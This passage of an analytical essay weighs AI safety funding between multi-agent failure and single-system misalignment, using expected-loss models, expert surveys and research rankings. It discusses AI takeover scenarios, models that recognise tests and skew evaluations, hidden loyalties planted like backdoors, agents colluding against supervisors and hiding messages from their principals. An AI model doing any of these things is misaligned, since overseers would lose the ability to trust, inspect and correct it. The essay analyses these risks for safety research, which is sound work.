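Principals may also ask their assistants for the wrong kind of help. A government might ask how to commit before its rival does, and a loyal assistant could speed up that race. Subtly misaligned assistants might design agreements that help AI systems cooperate at people's expense, and people might not be able to tell. Abstract bargaining theory is probably the easiest part of the research to postpone, but training methods, inspection agreements and rules about commitments have to be in place before the first powerful systems start to bargain.

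## Does multi-agent failure or single-system misalignment account for more of the expected loss?

The answer depends partly on whether misalignment is less dangerous with several powerful AI systems than with one dominant system. If it is, a multipolar forecast lowers the expected loss from misalignment as well as raising the expected loss from multi-agent failure.

### Are several systems safer than one?

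Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that people would fare better if many AGIs survive than if one defeats all the others. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If only one survives, there is a 10% chance that it shares those values. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will. People might also have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do today.

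If each of ten AGIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But on average only one in ten is aligned. If people's share of the future matched the aligned systems' share of power, ten systems would be worth no more to them on average than one. A multipolar world is safer only if a small aligned minority can protect people more than in proportion to its share of power.

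The table shows the chance that enough systems are aligned, depending on how many aligned systems people need. Each column assumes a different chance that any given system is aligned.

| Requirement for people's safety | 10% each | 50% each | 90% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system rules, and it is aligned | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| At least one of ten is aligned | 65% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| At least three of ten are aligned | 7% | 95% | Almost 100% |
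| At least six of ten are aligned | Under 0.1% | 38% | 99.8% |
| All ten are aligned | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 35% |

If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, ten systems are safer than one when one aligned system is enough to protect people, but more dangerous when three are needed. The last row applies if attack is so much easier than defence that any misaligned system could kill everyone. In that case, ten systems are far more dangerous than one even if developers are good at alignment.

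Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AGIs. Suppose one aligned system in ten is enough to prevent a misalignment catastrophe, and c is again the chance that multi-agent failure, such as war, causes a catastrophe anyway. People then survive with probability 0.65(1 − c), so a single system, with its 10% chance of survival, is safer only if c is above about 0.85.

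### Correlated alignment failure

The 65% figure assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If ten developers use the same methods, their systems could easily share the same flaw, and the chance that at least one is aligned could stay near 10%. Copies of a model add no independent chances, so a world with a million copies of three companies' models has at most three, which would give a 27% chance that at least one model is aligned.

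A commenter on Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft thought it unlikely that exactly one AGI in ten would be friendly. If alignment is much harder than developers' methods can handle, nearly every system will be misaligned, and if it is much easier, nearly every system will be aligned. Suppose the methods have an 11% chance of working, and that each system has a 90% chance of being aligned if they work and a 0.1% chance if they don't. Each system's overall chance is still about 10%, but the chance that at least one of ten is aligned is now only 12%. The multipolar world is then safer only if c is below about 0.16.

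In this example, needing six aligned systems instead of one makes little difference, because the chance of having six is still 11%. When correlation is strong, the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is therefore nearly the same in unipolar worlds (aU) and multipolar worlds (aM), unless people need every system to be aligned.

Developers who differ in care or method would produce less correlated systems. But the commenter asked why a company careless enough to build an unfriendly AGI would adopt the safeguards that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend. Variety makes it more likely both that at least one system is aligned and that at least one is misaligned, so its value depends on whether an aligned system can restrain a misaligned one.

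In 2021, one reviewer of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI expected misaligned systems to be easier to correct than the report assumed, partly because a dangerous system would not emerge in isolation. The reviewer thought catastrophe would require either a very fast takeoff or deception that lasted a long time and was correlated across systems. If so, having many systems offers little protection in the cases that could lead to catastrophe.

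### Correction and competition

Millidge's argument that developers can learn from early failures works even if none of the early systems is aligned. He points out that almost nobody predicted today's language models, and thinks alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors. Developers instead experimented with earlier models and found methods that work fairly well.

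Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, and that the first aligned one makes the world safe. A misaligned system destroys humanity 20% of the time and otherwise leaves developers free to try again. Their eventual chance of success is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2)

or about 36%, even if they never learn from their mistakes. If a misaligned system destroys humanity half the time, the chance falls to 18%. This benefit doesn't require independent failures, since a shared flaw that people survive is one they can study. It does require them to notice the flaw, which is hard if systems behave well until they are powerful enough to resist correction.

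But Millidge also warns that early success might not last, because competition may favour systems that spend nothing on people. If aligned systems start with 90% of all resources and grow by 90% a year, while misaligned ones double every year, the aligned share falls to half after about 43 years. Values could also drift as systems learn from one another, and most random changes would take them further from what people want.

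In a talk in December 2025, Millidge questioned whether competition destroys values. He argued that human kindness and friendship evolved under fierce competition because groups that cooperate do better than individuals who don't. Plankton species also compete intensely without one replacing all the others, because rivals gain more from specialising against a species as it becomes more common. If most AI systems were aligned, they would have a strong incentive to unite against a misaligned one.

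But one of his conditions for cooperative values to evolve was roughly equal power. AI systems might be roughly equal in power to one another but not to people, so competition could produce systems that are kind to one another and indifferent to people. In the 43-year example, an aligned majority would have decades to act against the misaligned minority. If each year's growth took a month instead, the majority would have less than four years.

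These arguments justify setting aM somewhat below aU for someone who expects developers to notice and survive early failures, but not treating ten systems as ten independent chances.

### Estimates by cause

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and published the results in 2021. The 75 who replied assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided 100% among the possible scenarios:

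- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of complete world domination and leaves a future with very little of what people value.
- Several AI systems that developers have accidentally trained to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
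- A war between humans, which would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI, causes the catastrophe through deliberate human actions.
- One or more actors intentionally misuse AI, outside such a war.
- Something else happens.

The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "something else". The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them a total of 50%. War is the scenario closest to multi-agent failure, so the typical researcher thought misalignment was at least four times as likely to be the cause. If we use averages instead of medians and count every "other" catastrophe as multi-agent failure, misalignment is still slightly more likely, with at least 45% against at most 43%.

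Respondents disagreed more than the medians suggest. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Median confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the single hostile system since they began working in the field.

In his 2023 estimates, Christiano defined an AI takeover as a world governed by AI systems that don't share human values or care much about helping people. The outcomes in the table don't overlap, and their probabilities add up to a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

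| Outcome | Probability | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% | Misalignment |
| People's AI systems build smarter ones, which take over later | 7% | Misalignment |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% | Multi-agent failure or misuse |
| Humanity ruins its future another way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% | Unclear |

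Christiano warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. He added that, of his estimates, only the 15% chance that people build AI systems that take over had much to do with his work. A commenter who put takeover at 24% was more sceptical of the other routes, because he thought it would take active effort to derail the world.

Critch gave much higher figures in October 2024, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He estimated a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first few AGI systems in a way that led to extinction. He gave another 50% chance that humanity would survive that stage but gradually hand control of the Earth to AGI, and then die out through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. He confirmed in the comments that the two scenarios don't overlap. If a loss of control leads to extinction through automated industry,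 he counts it in the 35%.

He calls the gradual process "industrial dehumanization". It resembles the production web in his 2021 essay, but he expects it even if AI systems obey their users. He thinks 1–10% of people would tolerate the process and gain power from it until they died too. He bases this mainly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he guesses that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps 10%, accept human extinction for the sake of other goals.

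That is weak support for a figure of 50%. One commenter objected that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power, so the harder task may be convincing them that it is coming. Another asked why obedient AI systems powerful enough to replace every industry wouldn't first kill everyone through some faster accident or deliberate attack. Critch's estimate for this kind of risk had also risen since 2021, when it was at least 10%.

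All three sets of estimates predate 2025 and may not reflect current views. More recent surveys address somewhat different questions. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, not broken down by cause. Of these, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, a danger that need not involve misalignment or multi-agent failure.

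MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a larger study of 272 specialists from 37 countries. It reports that they judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if current policies continued. The study's definition of catastrophe covers harms that could kill more than a million people, which is far short of extinction. The probabilities can't be shares of a single total, since 18 risks of at least 10% each would add up to at least 180%.

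### The estimates in the expected-loss model

To use Christiano's and Critch's figures in the model, a funder has to add a forecast of polarity. The table uses a multipolar probability of 0.67 with Christiano's estimates and 0.9 with Critch's. Misalignment is treated as equally dangerous in unipolar and multipolar worlds, so aU and aM are both 0.22 for Christiano and 0.35 for Critch. The last two columns give the implied value of c and the break-even forecast p*.

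| Estimate | Misalignment loss | Multi-agent loss | c | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, counting only deaths without a takeover as multi-agent | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.17 | None |
| Christiano, also counting the other ways of ruining the future | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Critch, counting all industrial dehumanization as multi-agent | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

In the first row, the multi-agent loss would be only 0.13 even if a multipolar outcome were certain, so no forecast of polarity can change the ranking. The forecast matters in the second row only because the funder counts dystopias and unwise commitments as multi-agent failures.

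In this model, the multi-agent loss can reach Critch's 0.50 only if p is at least about 0.77, even if every multipolar world that avoids misalignment then destroys itself. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.67 while keeping c at 0.85 reduces the multi-agent loss to 0.37, still slightly above the misalignment loss. Halving c while keeping p at 0.9 reduces it to 0.25, below the misalignment loss. These results therefore depend more on how dangerous a world of well-aligned rivals would be than on the forecast of polarity.

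If several systems are safer than one, the forecast matters somewhat more. With p at 0.67, setting aU to 0.40 and aM to 0.13 also gives Christiano's total of 0.22. A break-even point then appears in the first row at about 0.99, and the one in the second row moves only from 0.61 to 0.64.

Misalignment ranks well above multi-agent failure in both Christiano's narrow count and the 2020 survey. Critch is the exception, and his ranking depends on assigning a large probability to a process that has had much less scrutiny than AI takeover. If multi-agent failure mainly means war and ruinous competition between principals whose AIs serve them well, then misalignment probably accounts for more of the expected loss, judging by the published estimates. That judgement is weak because few people have separately estimated the danger among well-aligned rivals.

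### Causes that overlap

The expected-loss model counts a catastrophe as misalignment even if a race led developers to release the misaligned system. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the same catastrophe could be classified under an AI race instead. The paper asked language models to choose the main cause of a catastrophe from four options: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. Its definition of an AI race includes automated warfare, evolutionary pressure among AI systems, and competition that compels people to deploy unsafe systems, so the category covers parts of both misalignment and multi-agent failure.

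If racing causes 30% of the takeovers in Christiano's estimates, and his 9% for other deaths counts as multi-agent failure, then the ranking could reverse depending on whether the takeovers caused by racing are classed as multi-agent failure or single-system misalignment.

| How the funder counts a takeover caused by racing | Misalignment | Multi-agent failure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As misalignment, because the system was misaligned | 22% | 9% | 31% |
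| As multi-agent failure, because rivals forced its release | 15.4% | 15.6% | 31% |
| As both, because preventing either cause would have prevented it | 22% | 15.6% | 37.6% |

The actual risk is 31% in every row. The last row adds up to more because it counts some catastrophes twice. Half of Critch's 50% might similarly belong under misuse, if that half comes from people who want machines to replace humanity. Misalignment would then account for more of his total than multi-agent failure, 35% to 25%.

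*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by first dividing existential outcomes into those that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that don't, such as gradual, permanent disempowerment. Misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition can contribute to both kinds, and one may worsen another, as when competition weakens safeguards. Dividing the outcomes this way avoids double counting, but a funder still has to decide how much of each outcome better alignment would have prevented.

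Even the boundary between AI risk and other risks is uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that forecasters in 2026 disagreed about how much catastrophic risk involves AI. Some thought AI was so involved in every path to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others saw large risks that had little to do with AI. One forecaster might count a nuclear war in which both sides used AI for planning as a multi-agent failure, and another might count it as an ordinary war.

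### Unequal severity

An AI takeover need not kill everyone. Christiano put the chance that most people die because of a takeover at 11%, half his probability of a takeover. Greenblatt has guessed that, on average, about half of the people alive at the time of a takeover would die, with around a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. He doesn't count people who knowingly choose to change into something else.

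A funder who cared only about deaths within ten years would therefore compare Christiano's 11% from takeover with his 9% from other causes. If all of that 9% came from multi-agent failure, the break-even forecast would be about 0.82, whereas previously no forecast could reverse the ranking. A funder who cared about humanity's long-term future would also count a permanent takeover that killed no one as a severe loss. Christiano regards takeover as pretty bad on average, though some takeovers might lead to a tolerable future.

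People who focus on extreme suffering may give conflict between AI systems much more weight than its probability alone would suggest. An AI system that is indifferent to people might kill them for their resources but has little reason to torment them. In a conflict, an agent can gain by threatening to do whatever its opponent most wants to avoid, and it may carry out the threat to make later threats credible. If one side's AI system cares about people, a rival can threaten to make them suffer.

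Suppose that 2% of multi-agent catastrophes involve suffering on a vast scale, compared with 0.1% of misalignment catastrophes. In the original example with p = 0.5, the losses were 0.09 from multi-agent failure and 0.20 from misalignment. The probabilities of vast suffering would then be 0.0018 and 0.0002, so multi-agent failure would matter nine times as much to this funder, even though it is less than half as likely.

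The result depends almost entirely on the invented twentyfold difference between 2% and 0.1%. A misaligned system might cause suffering without any conflict, for example by running enormous numbers of simulations containing minds that can suffer. If that happened in 1% of misalignment catastrophes, the probability would be 0.0020, slightly higher than for multi-agent failure.

Threats between two misaligned systems could also cause vast suffering, but the model counts those worlds under misalignment. In the same example, misalignment catastrophes in multipolar worlds have a total probability of 0.05. If 2% of them led to vast suffering through conflict, that would add 0.001 to the risk that AI conflict research might reduce.

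## Which research is worth funding under each forecast?

Some safety research would be useful whoever ends up with power. Other research would be useful mainly if several powers survive, or mainly if one wins. A forecast of whether one or several powers will prevail should most affect funding for this specialised work.

### Work that helps under either forecast

Building an AI system that does a task safely may take more time, money or computing power than building one that does it unsafely. People in the field call the difference the alignment tax. A low tax helps under either forecast, but for different reasons.

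In a race with one winner, a careful developer has to do the extra safety work and still finish first. Suppose it is seven weeks ahead of a careless rival and has a year of work left. It still wins if safety adds 5% to that work, which is less than three weeks, but loses if safety adds 20%, which is more than ten weeks.

In a multipolar world, many developers have to take on the extra computing and testing that alignment requires. A company might readily accept 1% more training time, because it wants systems that obey it and don't expose it to lawsuits, but it is much less likely to accept a hundred times as much computing power and three more years of tests.

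A slow takeoff could make companies more or less willing to pay for safety. AI companies may be large and under heavy pressure to make profits by the time their systems become dangerous. A small laboratory whose founders worry about safety might give up 10% of its budget for it, but a trillion-dollar company would probably need strong public pressure to do the same. But a slow takeoff also leaves time for small and medium-sized accidents, which give customers and regulators a reason to demand safer products.

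Alignment research may be urgent even if takeoff is slow. Suppose takeoff lasts ten years and the research starts when takeoff does. If researchers need six years to find a good method, and governments and standards bodies need another five to get everyone to adopt it, adoption finishes a year too late.

Tests for hidden aims are also useful under either forecast. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems that recognise a test can make its results unreliable. When the evaluator Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output often stated that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of alignment. Possible remedies include removing the cues that reveal a test and watching for suspicious behaviour during it. A developer whose system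 is about to become dominant needs tests that still work when the system recognises them. Two rival governments also need such tests to learn whether each other's systems will keep to a treaty.

### Work that gains most in a multipolar world

Rivals may be unable to agree on limits unless each can check that the other is keeping them. Bengio and colleagues recommend research on hardware that would let companies or states prove they are honouring commitments without revealing proprietary information. In one possible design, each chip would keep a tamper-proof count of its calculations, and inspectors could compare the total with an agreed limit on training without seeing the model. They would also need a way to find undeclared chips, because the total would not include training done on them. A government that controlled every large data centre in the world would have much less use for such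 proof.

Monitoring whole populations of agents is a second example. Suppose a thousand agents each send a company ten requests a minute. Together, their 10,000 requests a minute may overload the company's website, but a monitor that checks agents one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each looks like an ordinary customer. If each agent carried an identifier linked to its operator, the company could see that 900 of them belonged to the same customer. Bengio and colleagues recommend such identifiers, monitoring of groups of deployed agents, and adversarial tests of several agents working together.

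Large populations also make rare failures important. Critch calculates that if AI systems perform some operation a million times, each operation must be about 99.99994% safe to give a 55% chance that none goes wrong. Ordinary testing can easily miss rare failures. A system that fails once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, but would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

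A single dominant company would also need to monitor its agents, as the Hugging Face incident showed. But it could read all of their records, whereas rival companies may refuse to share theirs. Monitoring is therefore harder in a multipolar world, and tools that work across companies are more valuable there.

### Work that gains most in a unipolar world

An AI system that follows its principal perfectly is dangerous if one person can secretly become its principal. For example, a chief executive might have engineers train the company's most powerful system to obey him even when the board or the law forbids what he orders. Researchers could look for such a hidden loyalty with the methods they use to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger. Developers could also require several people to approve any access to the system's parameters. These safeguards matter most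 if one system is likely to dominate, because no rival could then stop whoever had seized control of it.

Even if nobody seizes the system, someone has to decide whose values it serves. Computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions, deals with part of this problem. Suppose three equally large groups rank three policies as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
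|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| Three | C | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy the system chooses, a majority would rather have a different one. An AI system that only tried to do what most people want could not pick a policy, so its designers would have to choose a rule for such cases. In a multipolar world, different powers could try different rules and people could compare the results, whereas a dominant system might apply one rule to everyone permanently.

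The earlier expected-loss model left out the danger that people misuse an aligned, dominant system. If h is the probability that they misuse it catastrophically, the loss from misuse is (1 − p)(1 − aU)h. The table uses the values from the original example, aU = 0.3, aM = 0.1 and c = 0.2, and also sets h to 0.2.

| p | Misalignment loss | Multi-agent loss | Loss from misuse of unipolar power |
|---|---|---|---|
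| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

When p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the misalignment loss falls by slightly less than half, while the multi-agent loss goes from about a third of the misuse loss to about five times the misuse loss. A funder's forecast therefore matters much more for choosing between multi-agent safety and misuse research than for deciding whether to fund any alignment research at all.

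### Does alignment have to come first?

Critch and Krueger review 29 research directions in ARCHES and discuss how each might lower or raise existential risk. They want work on multi/multi problems, which involve multiple human stakeholders and multiple AI systems, to begin early because they expect powerful AI to spread to many parties. But they explicitly decline to argue for any ranking of the directions. Hammond and colleagues add that agents can be safe when tested separately and still fail together, which is another reason for multi-agent work.

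Critch was willing to rank fields on his own. In 2020, he scored ten of them by how much he thought further contributions would help prevent an existential catastrophe:

| Field | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (making AI systems' reasoning understandable to people) | 8 |
| Accountability | 8 |
| Computational social choice | 7 |
| Fairness | 6 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 |
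| Side-effect minimisation | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the basic theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 |
| Preference learning | 1 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 |

Critch's ranking favours only some multi-agent research. He gives multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score because he expects companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger people. He prefers work that would help people govern a society full of AI systems. Interpretability scores well partly because rival institutions could cooperate more easily if they understood each other's AI.

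These scores are very subjective. A reader who quickly scored the same fields gave preference learning 8 instead of 1 and computational social choice 3 instead of 7.

Critch objects to putting alignment first mainly because companies already have commercial reasons to build systems that understand what customers want. He also argues that progress in alignment lets them deploy powerful systems sooner, which leaves governments less time to negotiate treaties. He would rather fund research that makes future regulation practical. Companies can credibly say that a legal requirement is impossible to meet if doing so would take ten years of research, but that claim is much weaker if researchers have already published a method.

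A commenter on Critch's ranking who had worked for a medical-equipment company doubted that a lack of technology is holding regulation back. Regulators already make such companies document every step of development and can keep a product off the market if the records are poor. Governments could demand the same records from AI developers without any new research.

Critch's argument that alignment research speeds up deployment depends on how companies decide when to release a system. Suppose a company releases its system as soon as it fails less than once in a thousand tasks. Research that achieves this a year early brings the release forward by a year but makes the released system no safer. If the company instead weighs reliability against speed and cost, the same research could lead it to release a more reliable system. The argument is therefore strong if companies use a fixed threshold,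 but much weaker if they make trade-offs.

The main argument for putting alignment first is that an agent that ignores its principal cannot keep an agreement on its principal's behalf. Suppose research on negotiation raises the chance that two governments reach an agreement from 50% to 70%. The table shows the chance that they reach an agreement and both governments' AI systems carry it out, assuming each system's reliability is independent of the other's.

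| Chance that each government's systems comply | Without negotiation research | With negotiation research | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 5 points |
| 90% | 40.5% | 56.7% | 16.2 points |

A working agreement needs both reliable systems and successful negotiation, so neither alignment research nor negotiation research can replace the other. Negotiation research is worth about three times as much when the systems are reliable, and alignment research is worth more when negotiation goes well. Raising each side's reliability from 50% to 90% increases the chance of a working agreement by 28 percentage points without the negotiation research and by 39 points with it.

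Researchers have reason to start on cooperation before alignment is finished, because inspection agreements and verification hardware may take years to put in place. Critch also opposes leaving questions of social choice to future AI assistants, because people would then be less able to check the answers.

The order also depends on what would happen without extra funding. One reviewer of Critch's ranking put the risk of existentially bad alignment failures at 10% without special efforts to protect the long-term future. His estimate was that low mainly because developers already have strong incentives to align their systems. He still considered alignment relatively more important than Critch did, and was much more optimistic that ordinary governance would be adequate. He and Critch therefore disagree about how dangerous a world of aligned systems would be, which the expected-loss model represents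 with c.

Polarity does affect Critch's priorities. He expects developers to sell aligned AI widely instead of keeping it to themselves, and his case for computational social choice relies on that expectation. He acknowledges he might be wrong and welcomes research for a world in which a few actors keep the technology.

### What researchers recommend now

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to rank technical safety research for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They invited 515 researchers to take part between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 rated at least one of 105 research areas. Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

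- Importance: solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an additional $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings for each statement. The table groups some of these areas by the forecast under which they seem most useful. This grouping is not part of the survey.

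| Most useful if the outcome is | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Tests for deception, scheming and related abilities | 4.75 | 4.25 | 3 |
| Either | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Multipolar | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7 |
| Multipolar | Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 8 |
| Multipolar | Transparency and communication between agents | 4.00 | 4.25 | 16 |
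| Multipolar | Detecting and preventing collusion | 4.43 | 3.80 | 17 |
| Multipolar | Incentives and contracts for cooperation | 3.00 | 3.75 | 56 |
| Multipolar | Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 2.80 | 3.50 | 64 |
| Unipolar | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 10 |
| Unipolar | Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Unipolar | Reducing concentration of power | – | – | Unranked |

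All six areas in the survey's multi-agent category ranked in the top 18. The three areas in its cooperative AI and mechanism design category ranked 56th, 57th and 64th. Respondents therefore seem to favour measuring and monitoring groups of agents over designing rules that make agents cooperate. The categories overlap, however. Multi-agent metrics include ways to measure how cooperative, altruistic or spiteful an agent is, which researchers would need to tell whether new rules had worked.

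The exact ranks mean very little, because only four to seven people rated each multi-agent area for each statement. If one of the seven people who rated multi-agent metrics had scored their importance one point lower, the area would have fallen from 7th to 10th. People may also have rated their own fields generously. Different people may have rated multi-agent security and alignment methods, so the survey doesn't show that any group of experts prefers one to the other.

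The survey is also a poor guide to existential risk. A stock-market crash that cost $10 billion would count as severe harm, and a two-year limit disadvantages research that needs a decade. Reducing concentration of power received too few ratings to be ranked, so its absence doesn't indicate how important it is.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a two-day meeting that May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio and colleagues collected existing research proposals and revised their draft several times after participants commented. Their priorities include multi-agent work, tests for hidden aims, control of AI systems that supervise other AI, and protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their companion report on AI agents makes multi-agent stability one of its ten principles for managing risk, but describes practices for managing multi-agent systems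 as less mature than some others and still under research.

A document written to reflect broad agreement is useful for finding work that few experts oppose, but less useful to a funder who can afford only one of two projects, because it doesn't rank the priorities against one another. Bengio and colleagues identify research that competitors can share with little downside, such as some work on evaluations, risk-management standards and verification. They compare it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Shared methods are especially valuable in a multipolar world, because many developers need them and a funder pays for the research only once.

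The survey closed 16 months before the Hugging Face attack and the Singapore meeting took place two months before it, so neither document reflects experience of the attack.

### What the neglectedness figures leave out

O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask respondents how much money or staff each area already had. Their tractability statement partly covers neglectedness, because $10 million is a proportionally much larger increase for a small field than for a large one. A funder who multiplied the promise score by a separate neglectedness score would therefore count part of small fields' advantage twice.

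The promise score doesn't determine r, the ratio in the earlier break-even formula that compares the next unit of work in two fields. A score of 4 means respondents agreed with a statement, not that the project would remove twice as much risk as one that scored 2. To estimate r, a funder would need to know the current staff and spending in each field and to estimate what an extra researcher would achieve.

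The survey mentions some large grants for related work. Open Philanthropy gave $25 million for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks, and in 2025 it planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas of safety research. These totals don't separate multi-agent safety from the rest. A benchmark for office agents could count as multi-agent work if the agents had to work together, or as ordinary product testing if each worked alone.

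Critch's neglect scores cover more fields but are only guesses from 2020. He expected interpretability's score to fall from 6 out of 10 in 2020 to 2 in 2030, and the score for computational social choice to fall only from 5 to 4. If he was right, neglect is a stronger reason to fund social choice than interpretability in 2026. A current count of researchers in each field would be much better evidence.

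### Changing polarity on purpose

A funder can also try to make one outcome more likely, which helps only if that outcome is the safer one. With the values above, the total probability of catastrophe is 0.44 in a unipolar world. In a multipolar world, it is 0.28 if c is 0.2 and 0.55 if c is 0.5. The two worlds are equally dangerous when c is about 0.38. Leaving misuse of unipolar power out of the calculation lowers that value to about 0.22. Someone who thinks c is 0.3 would therefore favour a multipolar world if she counts misuse and a unipolar one if she doesn't.

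Stronger defences make a multipolar outcome more likely, because they make it harder for a leader to disable its rivals. The Singapore Consensus recommends AI tools that favour defenders in cybersecurity and help them repair flaws faster. The aim is to protect against cyberattacks, but the tools could also affect polarity.

Defence can be worth funding even if a multipolar world is more dangerous. Suppose c is 0.5 and better defence raises p from 0.5 to 0.6. If nothing else changed, the total loss would rise from about 0.50 to 0.51. But better defence may also make war less attractive, and if that cuts c to 0.4, the total loss falls to 0.45. Defensive tools could also protect a misaligned system or a dictatorship from everyone who wants to stop it, so the funder has to consider who would use them.

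Merging a country's AI projects makes a unipolar outcome more likely. The merged project could use its longer lead to make its system safer, but the merger would also concentrate power.

Suppose a merger lowers p from 0.5 to 0.3 while c stays at 0.2. If the merged project uses its longer lead to cut aU from 0.3 to 0.2, the total loss falls from 0.36 to 0.34. If the merger also removes checks on the country's leaders and raises h from 0.2 to 0.3, the total loss rises to 0.39. A funder who supports a merger therefore has a strong reason to support limits on who can command the merged project's system. The loss would be higher still if the merger led a rival state to attack.

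A merger between rival states' projects might avoid that danger, since neither state would have to fear the other's victory. But the states would first have to agree on how to share control, and each would need to know that the other had no secret project. Work on verification and negotiation, which gains the most value in a multipolar world, could therefore help to create a unipolar one.

### Could cooperation research do harm?

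Skills that help agents cooperate may also help them collude. Critch thinks the most useful projects in multi-agent reinforcement learning get separately trained agents to cooperate in a competitive environment, because this could prevent conflicts that harm people. But he warns that the same research could help machines cooperate while excluding people, who might gradually lose power to them.

Two neighbouring areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues show how these aims can conflict. One includes secure communication between AI agents to help them cooperate, while the other includes restrictions on communication to prevent collusion. Encryption that stops a competitor from reading two agents' messages could also stop the agents' own principals from reading them.

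Suppose a new method for cooperation reduces c from 0.2 to 0.16. If the method also raises aM from 0.10 to more than about 0.14 by helping misaligned systems act together, multipolar worlds become more dangerous overall. Unipolar worlds could become more dangerous too, because a dominant developer's agents might use the method against the developer.

Making agents better able to commit carries a similar risk, since it can make threats as credible as promises. Verification research carries less of this risk if it only lets an agent prove that it is obeying an agreed limit. A general tool for proving any commitment would also let an agent prove that it will attack unless its rival gives in.

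Funders can reduce some of these risks through the projects they choose. If a project trains agents to cooperate, funders could require its researchers to test whether those agents will also collude against a human supervisor. Funders could also support communication systems that keep messages secret from outsiders but give each agent's principal a readable copy. Agents might hide a second message inside that copy, so these projects would also need to test for hidden codes.
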